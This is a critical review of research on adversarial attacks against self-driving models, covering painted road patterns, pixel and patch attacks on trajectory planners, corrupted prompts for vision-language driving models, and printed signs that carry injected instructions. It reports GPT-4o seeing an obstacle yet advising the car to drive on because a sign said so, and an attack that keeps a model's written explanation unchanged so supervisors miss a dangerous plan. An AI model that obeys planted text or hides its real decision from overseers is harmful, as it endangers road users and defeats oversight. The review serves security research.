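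The method needed 61 simulated drives per scenario and at most two and a half hours, while Bayesian optimisation needed 1,000 drives and 7 to 25 hours. The method's patterns also did more damage across 40 scenarios. The difference was small with one black rectangle (4.25 points against 3.85) and larger with five coloured rectangles, which have 35 adjustable values (6.65 against 4.73).

This comparison may be unfair to Bayesian optimisation. Yang and colleagues describe an objective that adds up the steering differences before taking the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did in the weakest of the three earlier objectives. This affects the gradient method less because it uses recorded drives, in which the car cannot respond to the paint. Bayesian optimisation runs the full simulation, where the car's corrections offset the swerve in the total. The gradient method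 certainly needs fewer simulated drives, but part of the extra damage it causes may come from the choice of objective.

Yang and colleagues confirmed the ranking of the manoeuvres on many more roads. With five rectangles and no other traffic, the average penalty was 7.00 points on right turns, 4.17 on left turns and 3.00 on straight roads. They also tested the patterns in conditions they had not designed them for. With other cars and pedestrians on the road, the average penalty fell from 6.65 points at clear noon to 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset, so a pattern designed for midday kept about two thirds of its effect in the evening. But the driving network was still the imitation-learning model that came with CARLA.

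### Newer models with rules around them

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether road patterns still work on newer systems. They ran three unmodified programs from CARLA's public driving competition, NEAT (2021), Rails (2021) and TCP (2022), in version 0.9.10 of the simulator. Rails outputs driving commands directly. NEAT, like Transfuser, predicts a series of waypoints for a controller to follow, and TCP uses both waypoints and commands.

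Wong and colleagues used detailed coloured patches instead of plain lines. They optimised the patches with full knowledge of the driving network but not of the controller or other surrounding code. To stop a car whose model predicts waypoints, they minimised the squared distances of the waypoints from the car, which shrinks the planned path towards the car's current position. To steer a car, they pulled the planned path towards a chosen speed and angle.

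The stopping patches stopped all three cars on a straight road. With TCP, the result was the same in three trials, and a patch of random noise did not stop the car. A patch optimised without allowance for changes in colour and light also failed, so the attack depends on a close match between the patch's design and its appearance on the road. Daylight in CARLA had bleached the colours, so Wong and colleagues made that match easier by switching off the simulator's lighting for the patch, which an attacker can't do on a real road.

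The steering patches at first failed completely. On the straight road, the patch made TCP's network plan a path to the left, but the car did not follow it. Both TCP and NEAT have a rule that compares the planned path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two directions differ too much, the program ignores the network's path and steers towards the GPS point. The rule corrects the steering but not the speed, which helps explain why attacks meant to stop the car succeeded where steering attacks failed.

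The patch did take TCP's car out of its lane when the rule was switched off. Wong and colleagues calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the places in the simulated town.

NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rule, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its controller. Their control experiment suggests instead that the cause was a weaker patch. When they replaced the network's output with a constant wrong angle and switched off the rule, the controller passed the command on and the car left its lane. The patch only made NEAT plan a weaker right turn, an error that was probably too small or too brief to take the car out of its lane.

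The original finding therefore holds in part. Patterns on the road can still mislead newer driving networks and stop the car, but the wrong turns and crashes of 2019 are harder to reproduce, because CARLA's early models sent their steering angle straight to the wheels without a check. The steering experiments covered only TCP and NEAT, at two locations. A steering attack on Rails would be a fairer repeat, because Rails has no GPS rule and outputs its commands directly.

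Patches against more recent planners are similarly limited. On one recorded drive in *Off the Rails* (2026), they led to frontal collisions but never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way.

### Dependence on familiar cues

The kerb explanation implies that driving models link particular visual cues to particular manoeuvres without a general representation of where a car can go. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (*Fail2Drive*, 2026) found this weakness in current models without adversarial optimisation. They tested seven models in CARLA on pairs of routes that were identical except for one unfamiliar element.

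In the best-known scene, a wall stands across the road. In four out of five cases, it is printed with a life-size photograph of a road. The four strongest models normally score around 100 on that stretch, but all four scored zero with the wall there. SimLingo, which drives by camera, adjusted its planned path to follow the road in the picture. But the picture can't be the whole cause, because a score of zero means that the models also failed at the wall without a road on it. One of the four, PlanT 2.0, receives the positions of objects from the simulator and has no access to the picture. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, even though its lidar measures the wall regardless of what is printed on it. More likely, none of the models had learned to stop for an object of this kind.

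Removing a familiar cue can have the same effect as adding a false one. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign at a roadworks site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero, although the obstacle was still clearly visible.

Random clutter did much less harm. The models mostly ignored printed pictures and building materials that were not in their way, and textures stuck on stop signs affected only one of the four, SimLingo. It still recognised the sign but stopped too far from the line, which raised its stop-sign violations from 6% to 33% of the scenarios. To steer such a car with paint, an attacker would still have to find a pattern that resembles the right cue, and then get the resulting command past any checks the rest of the system applies.

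## Trajectory planners attacked through pixels and through a patch

Most of the digital and physical attacks described so far had different targets, so their success rates don't show how much less effective an attack becomes without access to the camera feed. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. They tested two versions of their attack, DERAIL, on the same four planners with the same objective. One version changes pixels across the front camera's image, and the other pastes a patch onto a nearby vehicle in the image.

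### One path out of thousands

All four planners turn images from three cameras into a map of features seen from above. They use this map to score a set of candidate paths, each a series of positions and headings over the next few seconds, and choose the path with the highest score. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical paths and adjusts them to the scene in two steps before scoring them. The three versions of GTRS score fixed lists of 4,096 paths (GTRS-DP), 8,192 paths (GTRS-Aug) and 16,384 paths (GTRS-Dense). The design seems to be still current, judging by the subtitle of *SparseDriveV2* (2026), "Scoring is All You Need for End-to-End Autonomous Driving".

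GTRS-DP scores a path by how closely it resembles human driving. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether each path would lead to a collision or leave the road. But these predictions are learned and depend on the same camera features as the rest of the score, with no separate geometric check afterward. A perturbation that causes the planner to miss a danger can therefore cause the safety predictions to miss it too.

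A planner that picks the highest-scoring path can turn a small change in the image into a large change in the path. Suppose a safe path scores 2.00 and a path into the car ahead scores 1.90. If a perturbation lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, the planner switches to the dangerous path. This is a different manoeuvre, whereas the steering networks' predictions in Chernikova and colleagues' tests shifted by a degree or two.

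*Off the Rails* includes a theorem about this margin. Let m be the gap between the two scores, ΔZ the change in the feature map, and L a limit on how much any score can change per unit of ΔZ. The theorem states that a change with ‖ΔZ‖ > m/(2L) is enough to switch the path. The proof shows only that a smaller change cannot switch it, because L limits how far the scores can move but doesn't guarantee that they move that far. The paper's tables don't list the margins, so the evidence that they are small is the success of the attacks. Longer lists of candidates should contain more near-ties, but they don't predict more collisions. Under pixel attack, GTRS-Dense has the longest list and the lowest collision rate of the four.

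### Three ways to drive badly

The attacker wants the planner to choose a dangerous path. The planner picks the highest-scoring candidate, but this step gives no useful gradient because a tiny change in the image usually doesn't change the choice. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace the chosen path with an average of all the candidates, weighted toward those with higher scores, while computing the attack. They then test the attack on the planner's real choice.

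The objective is a weighted sum of three terms. "Forward aggression" rewards a path that goes far ahead without swerving:

(1/T) · Σ xₜ − γ · Σ |yₜ|

Here xₜ and yₜ are the forward and sideways positions at future step t, T is the number of steps, and γ sets the penalty for moving sideways. "Boundary push" instead rewards a sustained sideways drift and a large maximum sideways deviation. "Sudden braking" rewards little forward progress and abrupt changes in speed. None of the terms requires the attacker to know the correct path.

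The terms partly work against each other. In a test on a smaller sample, removing the forward-aggression term cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 63.3% to 40.5%, but removing the braking term raised the collision rate of three of the four planners. An attacker who only wanted to cause a crash could probably do better with fewer terms.

The attack's objective still matters a great deal. DERAIL raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.99% to 38.4%. When Bouzidi and colleagues used projected gradient descent with the same budget to maximise the planner's ordinary training loss, the rate was 9.1%. Maximising the change in the image encoder's features had almost no effect, with a rate of 1.02%. A developer who ran only these generic tests would have thought DiffusionDrive much safer than it is.

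### A pattern for each frame or for each drive

Both attacks are white-box. They differ in what the attacker can change and how often.

| | Pixel attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Any pixel in the front camera's image, by up to 8/255 | A rectangle on the nearest suitable vehicle, in any colours |
| What the pattern is fitted to | One frame | All suitable scenes from one recorded drive |
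| Computing time | 1 to 2 seconds per frame | 10 to 20 minutes per patch |
| Access on the road | The camera feed | The outside of a vehicle |

The pixel attack, like Chernikova and colleagues' attack, is too slow for a moving car, but its speed doesn't matter here because the scenes are recordings. The patch would be made before the drive, but someone would have to get it onto a vehicle that the target then follows.

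The attack that Bouzidi and colleagues call physical was a digital edit limited to the area a physical patch could cover. The software found the nearest vehicle between 5 and 10 metres away and pasted the patch over the middle of it, at half the vehicle's width and height in the image. They used expectation over transformation to vary the patch's rotation, position, scale and shear during optimisation, but this doesn't reproduce shadows, glare or a printer's colours. *ALLUDE* (2026) describes the same shortcut in simulators, where a patch added after rendering doesn't respond to the lighting, and an error of a couple of pixels can make it look very different from one frame to the next.

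The test also favoured the patch because, according to the paper's supplement, the researchers optimised a new one for each recorded drive and tested it on the scenes from that drive. The main text instead describes one universal patch for all scenes. Brown and colleagues' "toaster" sticker, by contrast, had to work in scenes its designers had never used.

### How many chosen paths end in a collision

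The recordings come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real drives in several US cities and Singapore. Bouzidi and colleagues used about half of its test drives. The table shows the share of scenes in which the chosen path leads to a collision that is the car's fault.

| Planner | Clean (pixel test) | Pixel attack | Clean (patch test) | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.99% | 38.42% | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% |
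| GTRS-DP | 11.28% | 50.65% | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.51% | 45.04% | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.90% | 25.82% | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% |

The clean rates differ because the patch test includes only scenes with a suitable vehicle in view, so the increases are a fairer comparison than the final rates. The pixel attack raises DiffusionDrive's rate by 37 percentage points, and the patch raises it by 12. GTRS-DP is the planner most vulnerable to pixel changes, with an increase of 39 points, but the patch adds only 1.3. A planner's vulnerability to one attack is evidently a poor guide to its vulnerability to the other.

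The paper's conclusion gives the highest collision rate as 60.4%, but the highest in its results table is 50.7%. In the table, 60.4% is the share of scenes in which GTRS-DP leaves the road under pixel attack.

The two attacks also cause different errors. Pixel changes sent the planners off the road in 10% to 60% of scenes. The patch did so in at most 2.2%, about the same as without an attack. A patch in the middle of the vehicle ahead may make the planner ignore that vehicle without affecting how it detects the road's edges. Random patches had little effect, so covering part of the vehicle isn't enough on its own.

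Even with these reservations, the patch's effect on DiffusionDrive is serious. The collision rate rose tenfold, and the share of scenes with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. For GTRS-DP, the increase was only 1.3 points under such favourable conditions, so there is little reason to expect that a printed patch would work.

### A success rate close to a coin toss

*Off the Rails* also reports an "attack success rate" of 100% for the pixel attack on every planner and between 51% and 69% for the optimised patch. Random patches reach 42% to 55% on the same measure.

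This is because an attack counts as successful if it lowers the planner's score by any amount. A harmless change to the image will raise some scores slightly and lower others, so it should succeed about half the time. Success also appears to be counted per recorded drive, not per scene. All eight success rates in the patch table correspond to whole numbers out of 67, and in a separate table for a single drive every rate is either 0% or 100%. In that table, a random patch has a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, although it lowers the score by 0.01% and leaves the collision rate unchanged.

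The success rate can also hide a real effect. Against GTRS-Aug, the random patch succeeds on 47.8% of drives and the optimised patch on 50.8%, a difference of two drives out of 67. Yet the collision rate is 2.6% with the random patch and 9.1% with the optimised one. The success rate doesn't distinguish a drive where the planner selected a slightly less comfortable path from one where it repeatedly selected paths into the car ahead.

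### Why the patch does less

Bouzidi and colleagues say the patch has a weaker effect because one pattern has to work in many different scenes. Another of their experiments suggests this is only part of the reason. They computed one pixel-level perturbation in advance and added it unchanged to every front-camera image. The collision rates in this smaller test were as follows.

| Planner | Clean | One perturbation for all frames | A new perturbation for each frame |
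|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.87% | 34.74% | 44.29% |
| GTRS-DP | 14.72% | 44.71% | 54.05% |
| GTRS-Aug | 13.78% | 35.99% | 44.64% |
| GTRS-Dense | 11.12% | 15.24% | 37.27% |

With the fixed perturbation, three of the planners still showed about three quarters of the increase in collisions. Only GTRS-Dense resisted it. Since a fixed pattern can do this much damage when it covers the whole image, the patch is probably limited mainly by its small area and its position, not by being fixed. An attacker using a patch can change part of one vehicle, but not the road, the kerb or the rest of the traffic.

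The fixed perturbation also removes the timing problem, because an attacker inside the car's network would only have to add the same numbers to each frame. But no object on the road can change every pixel of the camera's image by a chosen amount, so the perturbation doesn't support Bouzidi and colleagues' conclusion that it shows physical attacks are feasible.

### Earlier attacks on UniAD

A fixed perturbation did much worse against UniAD, a 2023 planner whose tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy and planning stages are trained together. In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested UniAD on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

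| Attack | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One perturbation for all images | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| A new perturbation for each image | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Perturbations between the internal stages as well | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The fixed perturbation increased path error only about an eighth as much as the image-specific one did. The effectiveness an attacker loses by using one pattern for every frame must therefore depend on the planner, the objective and the variety of scenes, all of which differ between the two studies. Wang and colleagues tried to worsen the results of every stage at once, whereas DERAIL acts directly on the chosen path. This difference may also help explain why Wang and colleagues' collision rates are so much lower.

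Their most damaging attack adds noise to the images and to the information passed from one stage to the next. It helps show which connections inside the model are fragile. But it is an even less plausible threat than an attack on the camera feed, because the attacker would have to rewrite the planner's internal data while the car is driving.

*RobustE2E* (2024) extended this work to six attack methods and a second planner, ST-P3, which has fewer stages. On average, the attacks and image corruptions such as noise and fog raised the path error by 58% for UniAD and 82% for ST-P3. The paper attributes UniAD's smaller increase to its additional stages correcting one another's mistakes, but the comparison is weak evidence for that because the two models differ in many other ways.

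Their comparison of objectives is more useful. Perturbations designed to disrupt a particular stage, such as tracking, harmed that stage more than perturbations designed to disrupt the plan, but they often harmed the plan less. Like DERAIL's advantage over the generic attacks, this indicates that degrading a planner's perception is not the most efficient way to degrade its driving.

Attacks on steering networks had already shown that an attacker needs to consider the whole driving command. *UniAda* (2026) describes a single faint perturbation that disturbs steering and acceleration together in three older end-to-end models. It increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than DeepManeuver, its closest competitor, depending on the model.

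### An attacker without the planner

DERAIL depends heavily on knowing the target model. Perturbations computed on DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa. The two families use different image encoders and shrink the camera images to different sizes, which changes how much of a fine pattern survives. Some of the effect transferred between GTRS versions. A perturbation computed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score from 0.86 to 0.78, while one computed on GTRS-Dense itself lowered it to 0.57. Bouzidi and colleagues tested transfer only for pixel perturbations, not for patches.

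*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer. Its attack targets the Transformer, a type of neural network that many recent driving models use to process images. The attack encodes a camera image in compressed form, alters that form and generates a nearly identical image from it. It repeats the alteration until the Transformer's internal features have changed as much as possible, especially those for the road. Each repetition takes little computation because the generator needs only one pass to produce an image.

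In Zeng and colleagues' formal description, the attacker can compute gradients through the target's own Transformer, which is a large part of a white-box attack. Their claim that the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer applies only to their transfer attacks. Their method also relies on changing internal features, the objective that had the least effect on DiffusionDrive in *Off the Rails*. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the target models and the ways of generating the image differ, but they make it hard to predict whether either attack would work on an unfamiliar planner.

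Knowing the planner also gives the defender only limited help. Smoothing the images reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under the pixel attack from 44.3% to 27.2%, but smoothing, random noise and colour changes left the GTRS planners' rates almost unchanged. The attacker had not even adapted the perturbations to these defences. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a geometric check between the scoring stage and the controls. The check would need other vehicles' positions from a source the attack hadn't corrupted, such as lidar. A rule like TCP's GPS check, which corrects only the steering, would do little against forward aggression.

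### Four seconds without a new plan

These collision rates do not describe drives. As *NAVSIM* (2024) and *BLUE* (2026) explain, the planner produces one path per scene, and a simulated controller follows it for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The path then receives a score:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC a safe time to collision, and C comfort. A path with 80% progress and full marks on everything else scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the car causes a collision with another vehicle or leaves the road, the score is zero.

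A collision rate of 38.4% therefore means that 38.4% of the chosen paths would hit something if the car followed them for four seconds without updating them. A real planner replaces its path many times in that time, and the test doesn't show whether the later plans would correct the mistake or add to it. A patch grows in the image as the car approaches it, which could strengthen or weaken its effect. The supplement to *Off the Rails* calls the evaluation closed-loop, but *S2Planner* (2026) states that NAVSIM does not measure closed-loop behaviour with agents that react to the car.

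Research that makes traffic dangerous instead of altering images shows how far open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. *Challenger* (2025) generates videos in which another car makes a manoeuvre that is hard to handle, such as cutting in. *FocalAD* (2025) reports that in open-loop tests on these scenes, UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.63% to 3.95% and DiffusionDrive's from 0.09% to 1.67%. In closed-loop tests on the critical scenes from *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), DiffusionDrive collided in 37.5% of cases.

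That figure is close to DERAIL's 38.4%, but the scenes and scoring are different, so the similarity doesn't show that difficult traffic is as dangerous as a pixel attack. When the researchers trained DiffusionDrive on scenes like those from *Challenger*, it had a lower collision rate on the open-loop *Challenger* test than with any other training set they compared, but its closed-loop rate was 38.8%, no better than before. Training on scenes designed around DiffusionDrive's own weaknesses reduced the closed-loop rate to 19.2%.

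*RobustE2E* includes a small closed-loop test of pixel attacks on a planner. A fixed perturbation, computed on real photographs from nuScenes, was added to ST-P3's four camera views as it drove in CARLA. The average driving score over six experiments fell from 88.2 to 29.5. In one run, the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle, even though the planner kept replanning.

It is less clear how much of this damage required an adversarial pattern. The perturbation limit was 0.2, which would be 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, more than six times DERAIL's limit. In the open-loop tests, ordinary image noise was the most harmful corruption for ST-P3 and added 2.48 metres to its path error. The researchers describe no closed-loop run with random noise of the same strength. In the patch experiment, that kind of control showed that the success rates were misleading.

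## Vision-language driving models: patches, altered inputs and written commands

The planners attacked in *Off the Rails* turn camera images into a path without using language. A vision-language driving model also takes in text, may write out its reasoning, and then produces a driving decision or a path.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language driving model built by NVIDIA. It receives images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and, optionally, text such as a passenger's request or a navigation instruction. A language model processes these inputs and writes a short explanation, for example that the car should keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A second network then produces the path as 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart. One full cycle takes 99 milliseconds, and NVIDIA has driven a car running the model on city streets. Researchers can also build a simpler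 version by giving road images to a general-purpose chat model such as GPT-4o and asking what the car should do. The answer is a phrase such as "brake" or "turn left", which other software has to convert into motion.

An attacker can alter the images given to a vision-language driving model, as with any camera-based model. Language adds two more inputs to attack, the text prompt that accompanies the images and any words visible to the camera. The model's written explanation is also a new target, because the model takes longer to produce its path when it writes more.

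### Misspelled prompts

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacks the text prompt of two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, the second of which had extra training by reinforcement learning. It leaves the camera images unchanged and corrupts the prompt with random capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters. The attacker can change the text and see the model's outputs, but doesn't know its weights.

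They justify this by noting that speech recognition makes similar mistakes. But the main experiments corrupt the models' standard prompt, which a developer would presumably store in the software, so speech recognition errors wouldn't affect it. An attacker would need access to the car's computer to change it. The navigation instructions that Alpamayo 1.5 accepts are a more plausible target. Corrupting them worked about as well in open-loop tests, where attacks against the path succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the standard prompt.

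In those open-loop tests, the attacker could try up to 100 corrupted prompts on each of 195 recorded scenes. In the closed-loop tests, the model drove through 50 clips in a simulator and received a new random corruption each time it ran, so the attacker could not search for one that worked. *ICR-Drive* (2026) explains that language errors need closed-loop testing because the effects of a misread instruction can compound into a route failure or a traffic violation.

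The attack on the path succeeded in 72.0% of the clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48.0% for Alpamayo 1.5. To define success, Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured the distance D(t) between the simulated car and the position of the real, recorded car at the same moment. The attack succeeds if

D(t) with corrupted text − D(t) with clean text > 0.5 m

for at least four steps in a row. The rates fall considerably as the required distance increases.

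| Extra deviation required | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

Half a metre is an easy threshold to exceed because the measure compares positions at the same moment. At 10 metres per second, a car that stays in its lane but runs 50 milliseconds late is half a metre behind. The simulation also varies from run to run, and subtracting a single clean run doesn't remove that variation. Scoring a second clean run of each clip in the same way would have shown how often an attack is counted as successful when nothing has been corrupted.

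Few of the successful attacks ended in a crash. For Alpamayo 1, the attack on the path counted as successful in 36 of the 50 clips, but the corrupted text added only about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some corrupted prompts made it do so less often. These models are also unreliable without an attacker. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5, its successor Alpamayo 2 and four other models failed to avoid most collisions with objects inserted into driving scenes.

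The results of attacks on the reasoning are harder to interpret. Another language model compared the explanations that the driving model produced from clean and corrupted text, based on the object mentioned, its relation to the car, the implied risk and the planned action. An attack counted as successful if the meaning changed enough, even though a changed explanation can still be correct. The paper's main text gives closed-loop success rates of 48% to 62% for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5, but a table in the appendix gives 78% to 90% and 76% to 82%, respectively, for what appear to be the same settings.

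A simple filter that corrects spelling, capitals and stray characters reduced the open-loop attack success rate against Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. If the prompt is fixed, having the car compare the text with a stored copy could work better.

### The same words, a different path

*ReasonBreak* found that the explanation and the path changed largely independently. Large changes in the explanation often left the path unchanged, and some large changes in the path came with almost no change in the explanation. This weakens NVIDIA's claim that written reasoning could support safety checks while the car drives.

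In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used full access to Alpamayo's weights to alter its camera images so that the planned path led to a new collision while the explanation stayed the same, word for word. A supervisor who read only the explanations would not have noticed the attack. It worked in 52.6% of 154 recorded scenes when they could change every image, and in 35.1% when they could change only a patch in the forward camera's view. The test was digital and open-loop, so these are rates of dangerous plans, not crashes.

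### Patches on a bus shelter and a billboard

An attacker who uses a roadside patch needs no access to the prompt or the camera feed. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested patches on three research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which differ in how they connect images to language. In one scene in the CARLA simulator, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch, one square metre in size, was on a bus shelter. In a second scene, the car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier to its right, and a larger patch was on a billboard. The attacker wanted the model to recommend accelerating in the first scene and turning right, towards the barrier, in the second.

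The attack is black-box. It starts from random noise and estimates a gradient from the models' answers:

g ≈ (1/Nσ) · Σ [J(θ + σεᵢ) − J(θ − σεᵢ)] · εᵢ

Here θ is the current patch, εᵢ is one of N = 20 random changes and σ is their size. J measures how far the meaning of the model's answer is from a target sentence, such as one that recommends accelerating because the road is clear. If adding a change brings the answer closer to the target than subtracting it does, the patch moves in the direction of that change. Fernandez and colleagues report about 6,000 queries per patch, from 150 rounds of 40. They also describe testing each candidate under five random shifts in position, brightness and contrast, which would raise the total to 30,000.

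The table shows the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

| Model | Crossing | Motorway | Both | Without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

The bad advice also persisted, for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average. With one frame every half second, that is three seconds or more, too long for a majority vote over a few frames to correct. (The set-up can't be quite as described, however. At 85 km/h, a car covers the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, which allows about seven frames, not the 8 to 12 reported.)

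The patches also changed the models' descriptions. Dolphins' descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and 21.2% with it. With the patch, LeapVAD's descriptions still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least 16.6% of them. Fernandez and colleagues counted mentions by searching for keywords, so "no pedestrian ahead" would count as a mention. Even so, the overlap suggests that something other than a missed pedestrian caused some of the bad advice.

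The paper calls its experiments closed-loop but scores only the advice in each frame and reports no collisions. It also compares the patch with an empty panel, not with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern, so any large, strange picture beside the road might produce some of the effect. In *Off the Rails*, random patches barely changed the collision rates, but those planners had a different design.

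### One patch for several models

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, the same team (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an attacker needs to know which model a car uses. They designed a patch for each model by the same method and tested each patch on all three models, with five runs per pairing. These are the success rates at the crossing.

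| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the motorway, the transferred patches succeeded in 61.7% to 74.3% of frames. A single patch designed for all three models reached 63.5% to 69.8%. Combining the models' answers lowered the success rates by only 8 to 15 percentage points.

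The attack transferred far better than in most earlier experiments, including those with stop-sign stickers and with DERAIL's pixel perturbations. Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of the vulnerability to the image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into features for the language model. Encoders trained in similar ways may well share weaknesses. But the attack would also be likely to transfer well if the models were reacting to any unusual poster in that position, so the missing control matters even more here.

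The study's ranking of the models by their exposure to patches designed for other models is wrong because it uses a miscalculated transfer rate. The study defines this rate as a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed for. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, that is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01. The paper gives 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by 84.4, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. With the correct value, OmniDrive is the most exposed model, whereas the paper ranks Dolphins as the most exposed and calls OmniDrive partly isolated.

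The two studies also disagree about OmniDrive. Both used patches made by the same method, but on the motorway OmniDrive was the least vulnerable of the three models in one study (75.6%) and the most vulnerable in the other (85.7%). Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that all three models give bad advice near such patches, but not that one design is safer than another.

### Signs that the model reads

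In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) replaced the strange pattern with a legible sign. The attacker writes an instruction where the camera can see it, and the model uses the words in deciding what to do. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process, rather than in the software.

The attacker knows the model's task and its standing instructions, but can only query it and read the answers. A second language model proposes short phrases for a sign and receives feedback on which ones worked. A search then adjusts the sign's colours. The attack needs no gradients because it exploits the model's existing ability to read signs and take them into account. Developers want a driving model to do this, even with temporary signs it has never seen. The model receives the road scene and the attacker's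 words through the same camera and has no reliable way to tell a road authority's instruction from a stranger's.

Several results support this explanation. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so the effect doesn't depend on particular letter shapes. In a drone-landing task, GPT-4o made the unsafe choice in 72.8% of cases when both the wording and the colours were well chosen, 25.5% with good wording in plain colours, and 6.3% with poor wording in well-chosen colours. The wording mattered less for driving, where the corresponding figures were 84.2%, 66.2% and 58.3%.

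News reports often quote a success rate of 81.8% against "DriveLM", a method that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then asks for an action. The figure is the share of answers that matched the attacker's choice. GPT-4o gave the answers, using real street photographs from nuScenes to which Burbano and colleagues had digitally added the signs. The test involved no driving, simulated or real. The rate was almost the same on photographs the researchers had not used to design the signs.

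Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them with a small robot car in a hallway, where a second robot blocked the way. They used a task inspired by DriveLM, and the models that chose the car's action were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with openly available weights. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, incorrectly reports that DriveLM itself powered the car.

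| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New street photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

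Without a sign, InternVL2.5 already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time on the street photographs, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The sign had a much larger effect on GPT-4o, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to that model's better reading. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read would make this attack easier.

The robot-car figures also count answers to photographs from the car's camera, so they show that the attack still works when printed and photographed by a real camera, but not how often a moving car would hit something. The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it.

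### Recognising the danger and proceeding

A written command, unlike a hiding attack, can work even if the model recognises the object in its way. In one of the robot-car tests, GPT-4o's answer described the obstacle and warned of a possible collision, then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested this was safe. In a street photograph with people on a crossing, the model identified the pedestrians but recommended a turn across their path.

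A better pedestrian detector wouldn't fix this, because the model already had the information. The error was in how much weight it gave the sign. A model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its decision, as Feng and colleagues' results show for Alpamayo. But comparing the answers with and without the sign shows that the sign changed the model's answer, regardless of its explanation.

It is less clear whether models trained specifically to drive follow written commands as readily. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave the Alpamayo models correctly spelled malicious instructions in the text prompt, and the models largely ignored them. The average path error was even slightly lower than with the neutral prompt. This may be because Alpamayo learned mainly to produce paths that fit recorded driving, whereas a chat model learns to follow written instructions. However, these instructions were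 in the prompt rather than on a sign in the road, and none of these studies tested CHAI's signs on Alpamayo.

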